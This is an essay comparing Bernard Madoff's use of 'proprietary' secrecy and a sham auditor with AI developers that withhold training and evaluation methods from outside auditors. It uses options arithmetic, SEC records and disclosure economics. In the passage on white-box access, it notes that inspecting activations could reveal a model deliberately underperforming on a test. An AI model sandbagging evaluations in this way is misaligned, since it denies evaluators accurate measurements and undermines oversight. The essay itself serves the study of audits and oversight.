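# Trade secrecy and outside audits: what the Madoff fraud suggests about AI developers that withhold their methods

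## The Madoff fraud and the audits AI developers are asked to accept

Bernard Madoff was a New York stockbroker who ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history, paying earlier investors with later investors' money and reporting invented profits. The fraud lasted for decades, until December 2008. When people asked how he earned such steady returns, he said his strategy was proprietary. A little-known accountant certified the financial statements that clients received. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also keep much of their work secret, and some outsiders want to inspect it. Whether the Madoff case is useful to those outsiders depends on what Madoff hid and from whom, and on what AI developers hide.

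### The firm and the fraud

Madoff founded his firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, in 1960. Wall Street knew it as a market maker, a business that offers to buy and sell shares at prices it quotes and earns the difference between them. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001) placed it among the top three market makers in Nasdaq stocks, and Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq. Far fewer people knew that he also managed money, on a separate floor of the same offices.

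Individuals, charities, pension funds and hedge funds invested billions with Madoff. Some investors never dealt with him and invested through feeder funds, which collected their money and passed it to him. He told clients that he would buy shares in some of the largest American companies and use options to limit the losses, a strategy called split-strike conversion. He said they could expect high returns at limited risk. In *Don't Ask, Don't Tell*, a 2001 article for the financial weekly *Barron's*, Arvedlund reported that the accounts had returned an average of 15 percent a year for more than a decade.

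Madoff bought none of the shares. In his March 2009 statement to the court, reproduced in CBS News' *Full Text*, he admitted that clients' money went into an account at Chase Manhattan Bank and that he paid withdrawals from it. Office staff, many with little experience of the securities business, produced paperwork for trades that never took place, according to the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009). Madoff said the fraud began in the early 1990s, but prosecutors alleged that it had begun by the 1980s. He also insisted that the firm's market-making business was legitimate and profitable, although the prosecutors wrote that from about 2002 he had moved more than $250 million of clients' money to support that business and the firm's trading for its own account.

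A scheme like this can run for years but not indefinitely. Suppose a manager takes $1,000 from each of ten clients, invests none of it and reports a 15 percent gain after a year. The clients' statements total $11,500, but the bank account holds $10,000. One client asks for her $1,150, gets it promptly and tells her friends. The other nine clients' statements total $10,350, but only $8,850 is left in the bank, a gap of $1,500. After another year of invented gains at the same rate, the statements total about $11,900 and the gap has roughly doubled. A new client's deposit adds cash but also an equal debt, so it delays the collapse without closing the gap. The account runs out of money if withdrawals exceed deposits for long enough.

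For Madoff that moment came during the financial crisis of 2008. On 10 December he told two senior employees that the business was "all just one big lie". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Investment Adviser and Former Chairman of NASDAQ Stock Market Arrested* (2008), he had $200 million to $300 million left and planned to give it to selected employees, family and friends before turning himself in. Federal agents arrested him the next day. He pleaded guilty to 11 felonies in March 2009, and in June a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

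### How much money it was

Published figures for the size of the fraud run from $17.5 billion to about $65 billion, mostly because they count different things. The largest is the total on clients' statements, which was $64.8 billion across about 4,800 accounts at the end of November 2008. That January, Madoff had told the American stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that he had between 11 and 25 clients and $17.1 billion under management. InvestmentNews' *Madoff scam recovery hits $10 billion, almost 60% of lost money* put the fake profit on the final statements at about $47 billion and the principal lost, meaning cash that clients had paid in and not got back, at $17.5 billion, which together come close to the statement total. The law professor Klock, in *Lessons Learned from Bernard Madoff*, mentions estimates that up to $65 billion was stolen, but that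 can't be right, since most of that money never existed.

The cash figure is also a little uncertain. Wieczner (2016), in *Here’s How Much Madoff Money Was Left Up For Grabs*, used $20 billion. The $17.5 billion covers only people who submitted claims to Irving Picard, the trustee winding up the firm (Carrier Management, 2014), which may explain the difference.

Picard valued each claim as the money a client had deposited minus the money withdrawn. Under that rule, a client who had deposited $1 million and withdrawn $400,000 could claim $600,000, even if their statement showed $3 million. Some clients wanted the statement value instead, but a federal appeals court sided with Picard in August 2011, according to the website of his recovery effort (Madoff Recovery Initiative, 2025). He had recovered or secured $15.456 billion by 26 June 2026 (Madoff Recovery Initiative, *Informational Graphics*,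 2026). A separate government fund, which also accepted people who had invested through feeder funds, paid out another $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department’s Tenth Distribution Provides Over $4 Billion In Nearly Full Recovery*).

### A secret method and an unknown auditor

The comparison with AI developers rests on two features of the fraud, Madoff's secret method and his auditor. When *Barron's* asked Madoff in 2001 how he got his results, he avoided explaining by saying, "It's a proprietary strategy. I can't go into it in great detail." His auditor, David Friehling, was almost unknown on Wall Street. The firm's financial statements went to clients and the SEC with a certificate falsely stating that they met accepted auditing and accounting standards. The certificate let clients believe that someone qualified had examined the firm, even though Madoff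 kept his method secret.

At least one person treated Madoff's secrecy as a warning. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), presented to the Senate, describes an anonymous informant who wrote to the SEC in October 2005 that Madoff's company was "very secretive" and that "they refuse to disclose anything". The informant suspected a sophisticated scheme on a massive scale and had withdrawn more than $5 million. The suspicion was correct, but plenty of honest firms also refuse to disclose their methods, so this one case doesn't show how reliably secrecy indicates fraud.

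### Audits, assurance and trade secrets

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, activities and claims to find out whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets some standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition in arguing for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. Some of these researchers work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the demand for such work.

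An audit provides assurance, which is the confidence that others are entitled to place in the auditor's conclusion. The amount of assurance depends on how much the auditor checks. An accountant who adds up figures supplied by the client can confirm the arithmetic, but must ask the bank for the balance to confirm that the money exists. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. The AI audits available then could therefore catch errors, and perhaps some lies, but could not rule out a determined fraud.

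Companies often resist close inspection by citing trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A soft-drink recipe is a common example. A trading strategy that really beat the market would also qualify, because rivals who learned it would make the same trades and the profit would shrink.

Public disclosure makes information available to everyone, including competitors, and permanently destroys a trade secret. The secret survives confidential disclosure to an auditor, regulator or court that has a duty to keep it confidential. Protecting a trade secret may therefore be a weak reason for refusing an auditor, even when it is a sound reason for refusing to publish.

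Madoff refused public disclosure in his answer to *Barron's*, and an honest fund manager might have used the same words. But he lied to the SEC, testifying under oath in May 2006 that he had traded shares and options for his clients and that his firm held their assets.

Confidential disclosure also carries risks. Anyone who sees the material might leak it, and an auditor who works for several rivals carries knowledge from one to the next. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that auditors can spread good safety practices among developers, but a developer might worry that its methods will reach a competitor the same way. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their own systems. They suggest letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive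 information, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

### What an AI developer keeps to itself

A modern AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the weights so that the model produces more answers of the preferred kind. The general idea is public, but a developer may still withhold which questions it used, what instructions it gave the people who compared answers, and what text the model learned from beforehand.

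Evaluation methods are the ways a developer tests its model. Testers might send it 500 requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it refuses. The count means little without the procedure. If a model refuses 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once. Someone who reads only "99 percent refused" can't tell whether the testers tried each request once or a hundred times, or how hard they worked on the wording. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or held back bad results.

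An outside evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that examines its models or practices. An evaluator that checks claims against a standard is called an auditor. The least access an evaluator asks for is black-box access, which lets it only send the model inputs and see the outputs. White-box access also lets it inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Inspecting them may reveal a problem that the outputs don't show, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test.

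Other requests concern the company's paperwork. Training records would show what behaviour the developer rewarded, and written test procedures would show how it arrived at a published score. The company's incident logs record what went wrong and when, including failures that no test anticipated. Brundage and colleagues would add staff interviews and records of how the company makes its safety decisions.

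### Three reasons to say no

A developer that turns down such a request may, like Madoff, be hiding a fraud. It might have made up a test score or announced a safety test that nobody ran. In that case, a promise of confidentiality would not reassure the company, because it needs to hide its records from the auditor.

A developer that withholds its methods may be hiding a weakness that falls short of fraud. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. A company where this has happened may have run every test it claimed to and reported the true results, but would still prefer that nobody saw how limited the tests were.

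A developer that withholds its methods may instead be protecting something valuable or dangerous. A training method that cost a fortune to develop is worth much less once a competitor has it. Some information is hazardous whoever has it. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because publishing those details could help someone do it. Brundage and colleagues want deeper inspection but accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

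A company may have more than one of these reasons for a single refusal. The same folder may contain a training method that a rival would pay for and a test result that would embarrass the company if published. An executive who declines to share the folder can cite the training method without mentioning the test result.

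## How Madoff used secrecy to block questions, and what could be checked anyway

The outline of Madoff's strategy, split-strike conversion, was public. Feeder funds described it in their sales documents, and options traders recognised it. Madoff withheld the details of individual trades, such as when he bought and from whom, and kept outside auditors away from the firm's records. Investors could work out whether the strategy could produce the returns he reported, but they had to take his word that he was trading at all.

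### How split-strike conversion works

The strategy combines stocks with two kinds of option. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price (the strike price), so it pays out when the market ends below that price. A call gives its owner the right to buy at a strike price, so whoever sold the call owes money when the market ends above it. The feeder fund Fairfield Sentry published a description of Madoff's version, quoted at length in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009). In this description, he bought 40 to 50 stocks chosen to move with the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He also bought puts with a strike price below the market and sold calls with a strike price above it, using the income from the calls to pay for most of the puts.

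Suppose a manager buys shares at 100, buys a put at 98 and sells a call at 102. For simplicity, the two options cost the same and the shares pay no dividends.

| Index ends at | Shares worth | Put at 98 | Call at 102 | Client has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | +8 | 0 | 98 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 110 | 110 | 0 | −8 | 102 |

If the index falls to 90, the shares lose 10 but the put pays 8. If it rises to 110, the shares gain 10 but the manager owes 8 to the buyer of the call. Between 98 and 102, neither option pays anything, and the client gets the market's return. An honest fund would therefore have followed the market within a band. It would have lost money in almost every month when the market fell, though never more than 2 percent.

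A real fund would differ from this example, since forty shares don't move exactly like a hundred, and the manager might choose a wider band or sell everything for a few weeks. But the options still can't be a steady source of profit. The mathematician and investor Edward Thorp explained that fairly priced options with no net cost should add nothing to returns in the long run. When he reviewed a client's investments, he approved all of them except the one with Madoff, where the client had been making from 1 to more than 2 percent a month for over two years.

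### What Madoff told people who asked

For *The Madoff Case* (2009), analysts at the risk-measurement firm Riskdata tried to copy Madoff's strategy, but the published outline did not give the options' strike prices, how long the options ran or how often he replaced them. Clients also believed that he moved their money into cash before the market fell, but they did not know how he chose the moment. A rule that could predict falls would have been a valuable trade secret.

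Because Madoff was secretive about his method, investors who noticed that his outline couldn't account for the returns could assume that a secret part of the method, rather than fraud, made up the difference. A former investor told *Barron's* in 2001 that split-strike conversion was "not the whole story", a remark Kotz later repeated to the Senate.

Harry Markopolos, an options specialist, spent almost nine years warning the SEC about Madoff. In an early submission, kept in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), he listed the explanations investors passed around for Madoff's returns and labelled them as hearsay. Some investors believed Madoff profited from seeing the orders customers sent to his market-making business. Others thought he was really borrowing their money at 12 to 15 percent and keeping whatever he earned above that. Two told Markopolos that Madoff covered their losses himself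 in bad months to smooth their returns.

Madoff refused requests to inspect his records. According to Markopolos, a European fund investing for Arab clients asked to send in accountants from one of the six biggest firms. Madoff replied that "only my brother is allowed to audit us", because the investment process was proprietary. The fund still invested more than $200 million.

Four years later, SEC staff passed on a similar story in the email thread *Madoff Investment Securities* (Calamari, Dugan and Ricciardi, 2005). An informant had claimed that Madoff let no fund's independent auditor see his books and did not want the funds to reveal that he managed their money. This is weak corroboration, because the informant named one of the same funds and offered the same alternative theory of the fraud, and so was probably Markopolos again. The two accounts also disagree about Madoff's auditor, described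 first as a brother and later as a brother-in-law, and neither mentions David Friehling, who signed the certificates.

Madoff did talk to journalists. In *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2009), Markopolos described how the reporter Michael Ocrant got inside the firm and interviewed Madoff in April 2001. Ocrant's article in *Institutional Investor* reported doubts from traders, consultants and other money managers, many of whom knew split-strike conversion well and questioned how it could produce such consistent returns.

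Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors, truthfully, that the SEC had already examined his operations. This was a better answer than secrecy, but some firms still stayed away. The Geneva investment firm Peak Partners complained of a "total lack of transparency" but reached the right conclusion by piecing together facts from outside Madoff's firm. Knab (2008) published its reasoning with *Harry Markopolos submission to the SEC (November 7th 2005!)*.

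### Markopolos's memorandum

Markopolos became interested in Madoff because his employer, Rampart Investment Management, asked him to copy Madoff's strategy so that it could sell a competing product. He already ran a similar strategy, which earned about two-thirds of the market's return and lost money when the market fell. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), he recalled suspecting fraud within five minutes of reading a feeder fund's one-page sales document and being sure of it within four hours.

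Harry Markopolos wrote to the SEC in 2000 and 2001. In November 2005 he sent the fullest version, titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*. The memorandum ran to 21 pages, according to CNN Money, and listed 29 warning signs. Checking the statistical ones required only public market figures and the returns that feeder funds showed to prospective investors.

One warning sign was that Madoff's reported returns barely moved with the market. Correlation measures how closely two sets of returns move together, from zero for no relation to 100 percent for lockstep. Markopolos expected a fund like Madoff's to have a correlation of about 50 percent with the S&P 500, a broader index of American shares, and would have accepted 30 to 60 percent. Madoff's was 6 percent. In August 1998 the S&P 500 fell 14.58 percent and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 percent. In January 2000 it fell 5.09 percent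 and he reported a gain of 2.72 percent. With the strike prices in the example above, an honest fund would have lost about 2 percent in each month.

The number of losing months was just as odd. The first submission covered 87 months. The S&P 500 fell in 26 of them, and Madoff reported losses in three. By the time of the 2005 memorandum, the record covered nearly 15 years, and *The rat without tail*, a later article about the memorandum, counts seven very small losses in that period. If the market kept falling about three months in ten, an honest fund would have had around 50 losing months.

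Markopolos also compared Madoff's returns with those of Gateway, a publicly traded fund that was the most similar real fund he knew of. Gateway had returned 10.27 percent a year from 1993 to 1999, against Madoff's 15.62 percent. In 1994, when the S&P 500 returned only 1.33 percent, Gateway made 5.57 percent and Madoff reported 13.12 percent. One comparison fund doesn't prove much, since Madoff might have been better at the strategy, but it gives an idea of what the strategy earned in practice.

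The option-volume test checked whether enough options existed for Madoff to be doing what he described. Markopolos ran it in his first submission, using figures for 2 May 2000. Each option on the S&P 100 covered $100 times the index, which stood at 776.75, so one contract protected $77,675 of shares. Madoff had said his options covered the full value of the shares. Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed between $3 billion and $7 billion at the time.

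- To cover $3 billion, Madoff needed $3 billion ÷ $77,675, or about 38,600 puts and as many calls.
- To cover $7 billion, he needed about 90,100 of each.
- On the Chicago exchange, investors held 122,731 puts and 102,745 calls in total.

On the lower estimate of $3 billion, Madoff would have accounted for more than a third of all the calls outstanding, and on the higher one for nearly nine-tenths. Markopolos argued that other traders would have noticed so large a customer and moved prices against him. The lower estimate is grounds for strong suspicion but not proof, since a third of the market is a large but possible share. The evidence became stronger as the fraud grew. Markopolos put Madoff's assets at $30 billion by November 2005, which at the 2000 contract value would have required about 386,000 calls, almost four times as many as had existed on that day in May.

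Madoff could have bought options privately from banks instead of on the exchange. Employees of another investment firm considered this in emails that SEC examiners found in 2004, but couldn't imagine who would have sold him so many. Every put he bought needed a seller who would lose money in a crash, and several firms that looked for such sellers found no sign of them.

### Rebuilding the strategy

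After the collapse, the academics Bernard and Boyle tested the returns more carefully. They compared Fairfield Sentry's reported results for the 215 months from December 1990 to October 2008 with what an investor would have earned by actually following the strategy. Their imaginary investor held the S&P 500 and each month bought a put 5 percent below the market and sold a call 5 percent above it, with both options priced by a standard formula.

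| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average yearly return | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| Reconstructed split-strike conversion | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% |

Volatility measures how widely returns swing around their average. Fairfield Sentry's reported return was believable, and slightly lower than the reconstruction's, but the reconstruction's returns swung more than four times as much. Investors often combine return and volatility in the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility. Fairfield Sentry's ratio was 2.47 and the reconstruction's was 0.657.

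Even 0.657 was an overestimate, because the formula priced puts and calls as if the market expected the same volatility for both, while investors actually pay extra for protection against a crash. When Bernard and Boyle used realistic prices, the puts cost more and the calls earned less, which cut the return by about 5 percentage points a year. Markopolos had gone further, claiming that the strategy as described could hardly earn anything after fees. The reconstruction doesn't support that claim, but it does support his claim that the returns were too smooth for the strategy.

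A manager could reduce the swings by narrowing the band between the put and the call, but only by giving up return. In the limiting case, the put and the call are both at 100, and the client ends every month with 100 whatever the market does, plus the difference between the two option prices. Bernard and Boyle show that the client's return is then exactly the interest on a risk-free investment. Fairfield Sentry was reporting about 6 percentage points a year more than that, with hardly any more risk. They cite another team's calculation that Madoff would have needed to gain an extra 8.5 percent a year by picking better shares, before allowing for realistic option prices. A manager who could do that would have had little need for so many puts.

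The details that Madoff kept secret could not have explained his returns either. Riskdata's analysts tried a range of strike prices, option lengths and replacement schedules, and none matched his reported performance. They did this in 2009, when they already knew he was a fraud, but investors had had the returns and the outline of his strategy for years.

These tests could show that Madoff wasn't earning his returns the way he described, but not that the returns were invented. Markopolos seriously considered that Madoff might be front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price movement they cause. That is illegal, but the profits would have been real. In 2000 he calculated that Madoff could make 3 to 12 cents a share this way. He dropped it as a likely explanation only when his estimates of the fund's size grew so large that the firm's customers would have noticed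 the front-running. Even in the 2005 memorandum, he left a slight chance of it.

Madoff could also change his description of the strategy. When SEC examiners raised the options in 2005, he told them he had stopped using options after January 2004, which would have made the volume test irrelevant if true. But his claim contradicted the strategy his feeder funds were still selling, and Fairfield Sentry had trade confirmations from 2005 that listed options on the S&P 100.

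### What the SEC asked

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business between June 1992 and December 2008, according to Kotz, who investigated the failure as its inspector general. The SEC opened three examinations and two investigations, but its staff did not confirm Madoff's trading with an independent party in any of them.

The first complaint, in 1992, concerned a company that offered "100%" safe investments and placed all its customers' money with Madoff. The SEC suspected the company of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure the customers got their money back, but it did not ask whether Madoff had paid them with money from his other clients. Examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks how many shares each member firm holds, but they got them from Madoff instead. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance that going to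 DTC would have exposed the fraud then, 16 years before it collapsed.

In May 2003 a hedge fund manager complained that nobody else could reproduce Madoff's returns and questioned whether he was trading as many options as he claimed. That complaint led the SEC's Washington office to examine Madoff, and the emails found in 2004 led its New York office to do the same. Neither team knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it. Both concentrated on front-running, so they examined how he traded without asking whether he was trading at all.

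The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how the New York examiners asked Madoff how many advisory clients he had. He said none, then four, then "closer to 15". He also told them he traded in Europe before the American markets opened and that Barclays handled the trades in London. The examiners wrote to Barclays, which replied that Madoff's account had no recent transactions but that its British affiliate also dealt with a Madoff company. Nobody contacted the affiliate. One examiner had written a note asking who was selling Madoff his options, but the team dropped the subject after Madoff said he no longer used them.

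Madoff became angry and secretive when the examiners asked for certain documents. The review's consultants thought the examiners should have recognised this as a sign of deliberate deception. That is easier to say in hindsight, because honest executives also lose their temper with inspectors. His changing answers were better evidence, because the examiners could have checked them by telephoning his clients. They had a list of his clients, but some believed they might face legal liability if they called the feeder funds.

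The Washington team came closer, drafting a letter in December 2003 that asked the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' own regulator, for Madoff's trading data. The team never sent it, and later explained that the data would have taken too long to review. Managers then moved the team to another project, and the examination never reached a formal conclusion.

These examinations made the SEC harder to persuade when the 2005 memorandum arrived. In the email thread *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (2005), the examiner Peter Lamore told colleagues that the informant, Markopolos, wanted a reward and lacked the examiners' detailed understanding of Madoff's operations. Markopolos had said he wanted a reward, but that had no bearing on whether his arithmetic was right. Although the examiners had seen mostly what Madoff had shown or told them, Lamore's colleague John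 Nee replied that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does" but that a Ponzi scheme seemed unlikely from what they had seen.

The SEC's enforcement lawyers opened an investigation but spent most of it on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had been told enough. They did ask the NASD whether he held any options on a particular date. The NASD found none, but the lawyers did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms that supposedly traded with him, but decided not to send it.

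SEC investigators once asked Madoff for his DTC account number, and he gave it to them. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to the ABA Journal. He expected them to call DTC on Monday morning, but nobody did.

Hamilton (2009) notes that the SEC could inspect all of the firm's books, even though Madoff's investment business was unregistered during the examinations. Kotz looked for corruption and found no evidence that personal or financial ties to the Madoff family had influenced the SEC's work.

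### The records the SEC never requested

In 2009 the inspector general's consultants made the check that the examiners had skipped. For 14 of the stocks that Madoff claimed to have bought for Fairfield Sentry, they compared his paperwork with DTC's records for 26 January 2005. The paperwork showed 35,682,300 shares, but DTC's records showed 90,200, most of which probably belonged to the firm's market-making business.

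Clients' shares should have appeared in that DTC account because Madoff was also their custodian, the party that holds a client's assets and can confirm they exist. Many investors use a separate custodian, so a manager who invents a purchase also has to fool the bank that supposedly received the shares. Madoff's clients lacked this protection because his own firm claimed to make the trades, hold the shares and send out the statements.

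The consultants also compared trading volumes for the same 14 shares over four days in March 2005. The statements for Kingate, another feeder fund manager, showed between two and 12 times as much trading as Madoff's whole firm had reported to the NASD. On 14 March, for example, Kingate's two funds appeared to have traded 1,643,600 Oracle shares, while the firm had reported about 136,850. The firm's total should have been larger than Kingate's, since it also included the market-making business.

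Neither comparison required Madoff to disclose his method. The number of Oracle shares in an account on one evening doesn't reveal why the manager bought them or when he plans to sell. A rival might work out his timing from a long series of daily holdings, but the SEC was not a rival. DTC and the NASD routinely collected these figures from every member firm, so Madoff would not have had to hand anything over. An honest manager would have passed both checks without revealing his strategy.

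A full account of Madoff's method would not have shown whether he was trading. He could have written down precise rules for choosing shares, buying options and moving into cash, and an expert might have found them sensible even if he had never placed an order. When examiners asked him about his method, he could invent another answer, but DTC had no reason to protect him.

The check had gaps. American records would not have included trades in Europe, where Madoff said he bought the shares, so an examiner would have needed to follow up with European regulators. The SEC Office of Inspector General considered his story implausible, because he claimed to trade hundreds of thousands of shares in each of several large American companies, and few people traded those shares in Europe before the American markets opened. On some days, Fairfield Sentry's paperwork also showed its entire portfolio in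 Treasury bills (short-term government debt). An examiner who picked one of those days would have had no shares to look for, and foreign institutions could hold the bills beyond the SEC's reach. The consultants concluded that the mismatch would have been a serious warning sign and that further inquiry would probably have uncovered the fraud. Kotz was more confident and said that a call to DTC would have shown immediately that Madoff was not trading anywhere near the volume on his statements.

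Investors could not have made that call themselves, because only regulators, Nasdaq and the clearing organisations could see the firm's records. The feeder funds and their auditors would have needed special legal authority. How much the funds could have learned from their own paperwork is still in dispute. In an August 2025 report for the trustee recovering victims' money, Hirsch argued that documents available to Fairfield's managers showed that no trades were taking place. A defence expert maintained that the managers' conduct was consistent with a good-faith belief that Madoff was trading.

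At least one investor seems to have checked Madoff's trades against public records. Markopolos (2009), in the email *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, repeated a story from a former colleague about a manager at another fund. The manager asked Madoff for his trade tickets and compared them with the public feed that lists the time and price of every options trade on American exchanges. None of the tickets matched, and the manager withdrew the fund's money.

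## What a refusal to disclose tells an outsider

Madoff refused to explain his strategy to *Barron's* and refused to let an investor's accountants inspect his records. An outsider can learn more from a refusal when honest firms rarely refuse the same request. Many honest fund managers would also have declined to explain their strategies to *Barron's*, but presumably far fewer would stop an accountant from confirming that the assets exist.

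### Secrecy as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If 2 percent of firms are frauds, the odds that any one firm is a fraud are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

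The likelihood ratio is how often a sign appears among frauds divided by how often it appears among honest firms. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so seeing it doesn't change the odds that a firm is a fraud. The economist Paul Milgrom calls such a signal neutral in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 firms are frauds, and that 90 percent of frauds and 60 percent of honest firms are secretive about their methods. (All percentages here are illustrative, not estimates for any real industry.) That makes 18 secretive frauds and 588 secretive honest firms. An outsider who knows only that a firm is secretive should put the chance of fraud at 18 in 606, or about 3 percent. This is only slightly higher than the starting figure of 2 percent because the likelihood ratio is just 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5.

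Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms are frauds, and an outsider asks each firm for an independent check, such as letting a bank confirm its holdings. If 90 percent of the frauds and 5 percent of the honest firms refuse, that makes 18 frauds and 49 honest firms. The chance that a refusing firm is a fraud is then 18 in 67, or about 27 percent.

| What the firm does | Frauds | Honest firms | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fraud |
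|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its methods secret | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Refuses an independent check | 90% | 5% | 18 | 27% |
| Accepts an independent check | 10% | 95% | about 0.1 | 0.2% |

If the chance of fraud is 27 percent, the firm is still probably honest. Whether that chance of fraud is high enough to act on depends on the action. A client can reasonably move her savings elsewhere because of it, but a court couldn't convict anyone on it.

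The result also depends heavily on the assumed share of frauds. If only 0.5 percent of firms were frauds, the same refusal would raise the chance of fraud to about 8 percent. If 10 percent were, it would raise the chance to 67 percent. The result depends just as much on what the outsider requests. Most honest firms will refuse an intrusive request, such as one for a complete copy of their trading software, so a refusal reveals little. If 20 percent of honest firms refused the check instead of 5 percent, the chance of fraud after a refusal would drop from 27 percent to 8 percent.

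Counting secrecy and refusal as separate signs would overstate the chance of fraud, because the firms that refuse a check are probably the same ones that keep their methods secret. Multiplying the ratio for secrecy, 1.5, by the ratio for refusal, 18, gives 27 and a 36 percent chance of fraud, but only if the two signs are unrelated both among frauds and among honest firms. If every firm that refuses is also secretive, secrecy adds nothing once an outsider knows about the refusal, and the chance stays at 27 percent.

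Sorting firms into frauds and honest ones also leaves out firms that are hiding a weakness. Suppose that the 1,000 firms include 20 frauds, 200 that have committed no fraud but have an embarrassing weakness, and 780 with nothing to hide. If 90 percent of the frauds, 40 percent of the firms with a weakness and 5 percent of the rest refuse the check, the 137 refusals come from 18 frauds, 80 firms with a weakness and 39 with nothing to hide. With these numbers, a firm that refuses has a 13 percent chance of being a fraud and a 58 percent chance of hiding an embarrassing weakness. For someone worried about the safety of an AI model, the weakness may matter as much as fraud.

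Nearly all AI developers are secretive about some subjects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, rather than from growing secrecy. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Stanford University (2025) describes the entire industry as "systemically opaque" on these topics.

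Silence about training data is therefore close to Milgrom's neutral signal. If every deceptive developer and 95 percent of honest ones kept quiet about it, an outsider who had put the chance of deception at 2 percent would raise it only to 2.1 percent. Silence doesn't clear a developer either, because it leaves the outsider's original suspicion almost unchanged.

### Why silence can be bad news

Economists have studied when an honest firm would stay silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can label the box with the number or leave it unlabeled, but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later.

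Suppose a seller leaves the label off a box of apples. If there were three apples inside, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more, so a careful buyer concludes that the box is empty. If the seller writes "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The seller can't gain by being vague and might as well write the true number. Grossman found that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has no reputation to protect.

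Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students average 2.9, so employers assume 2.9 of anyone who says nothing. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 want to reveal their grades too. This continues until only students with the very lowest grades have no reason to reveal them.

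Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman conceals is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

This reasoning lets an outsider treat secrecy as an admission that something is wrong only when disclosure costs nothing and the disclosed facts are easy to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. An AI developer's claim that its model is safe has the same problem. But an evaluator with access to the model could test a claim that it refused 495 of 500 listed requests, with one attempt at each. Silence is much more suspicious when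 the developer could have given an answer that can be checked.

Milgrom also assumes that the buyer knows when the salesman is holding something back. Outsiders often can't tell when a company is doing this, since they may not know that a particular document exists.

### When disclosure has a cost

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. The cost might be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or a proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses when disclosure helps its competitors.

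A simple version of his argument has firms whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Outsiders value each firm at its quality if they know it, and otherwise at the average quality of silent firms. Disclosure costs a firm an amount *c*, so a firm of quality *x* ends up with *x* − *c* if it discloses. The best firms disclose and the rest stay silent. Call the dividing line *t*. The silent firms have qualities between 0 and *t*, so they average *t*/2. A firm exactly on the line does equally well either way:

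*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and so *t* = 2*c*

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that stay silent | Average quality of silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effectively none | 0 |
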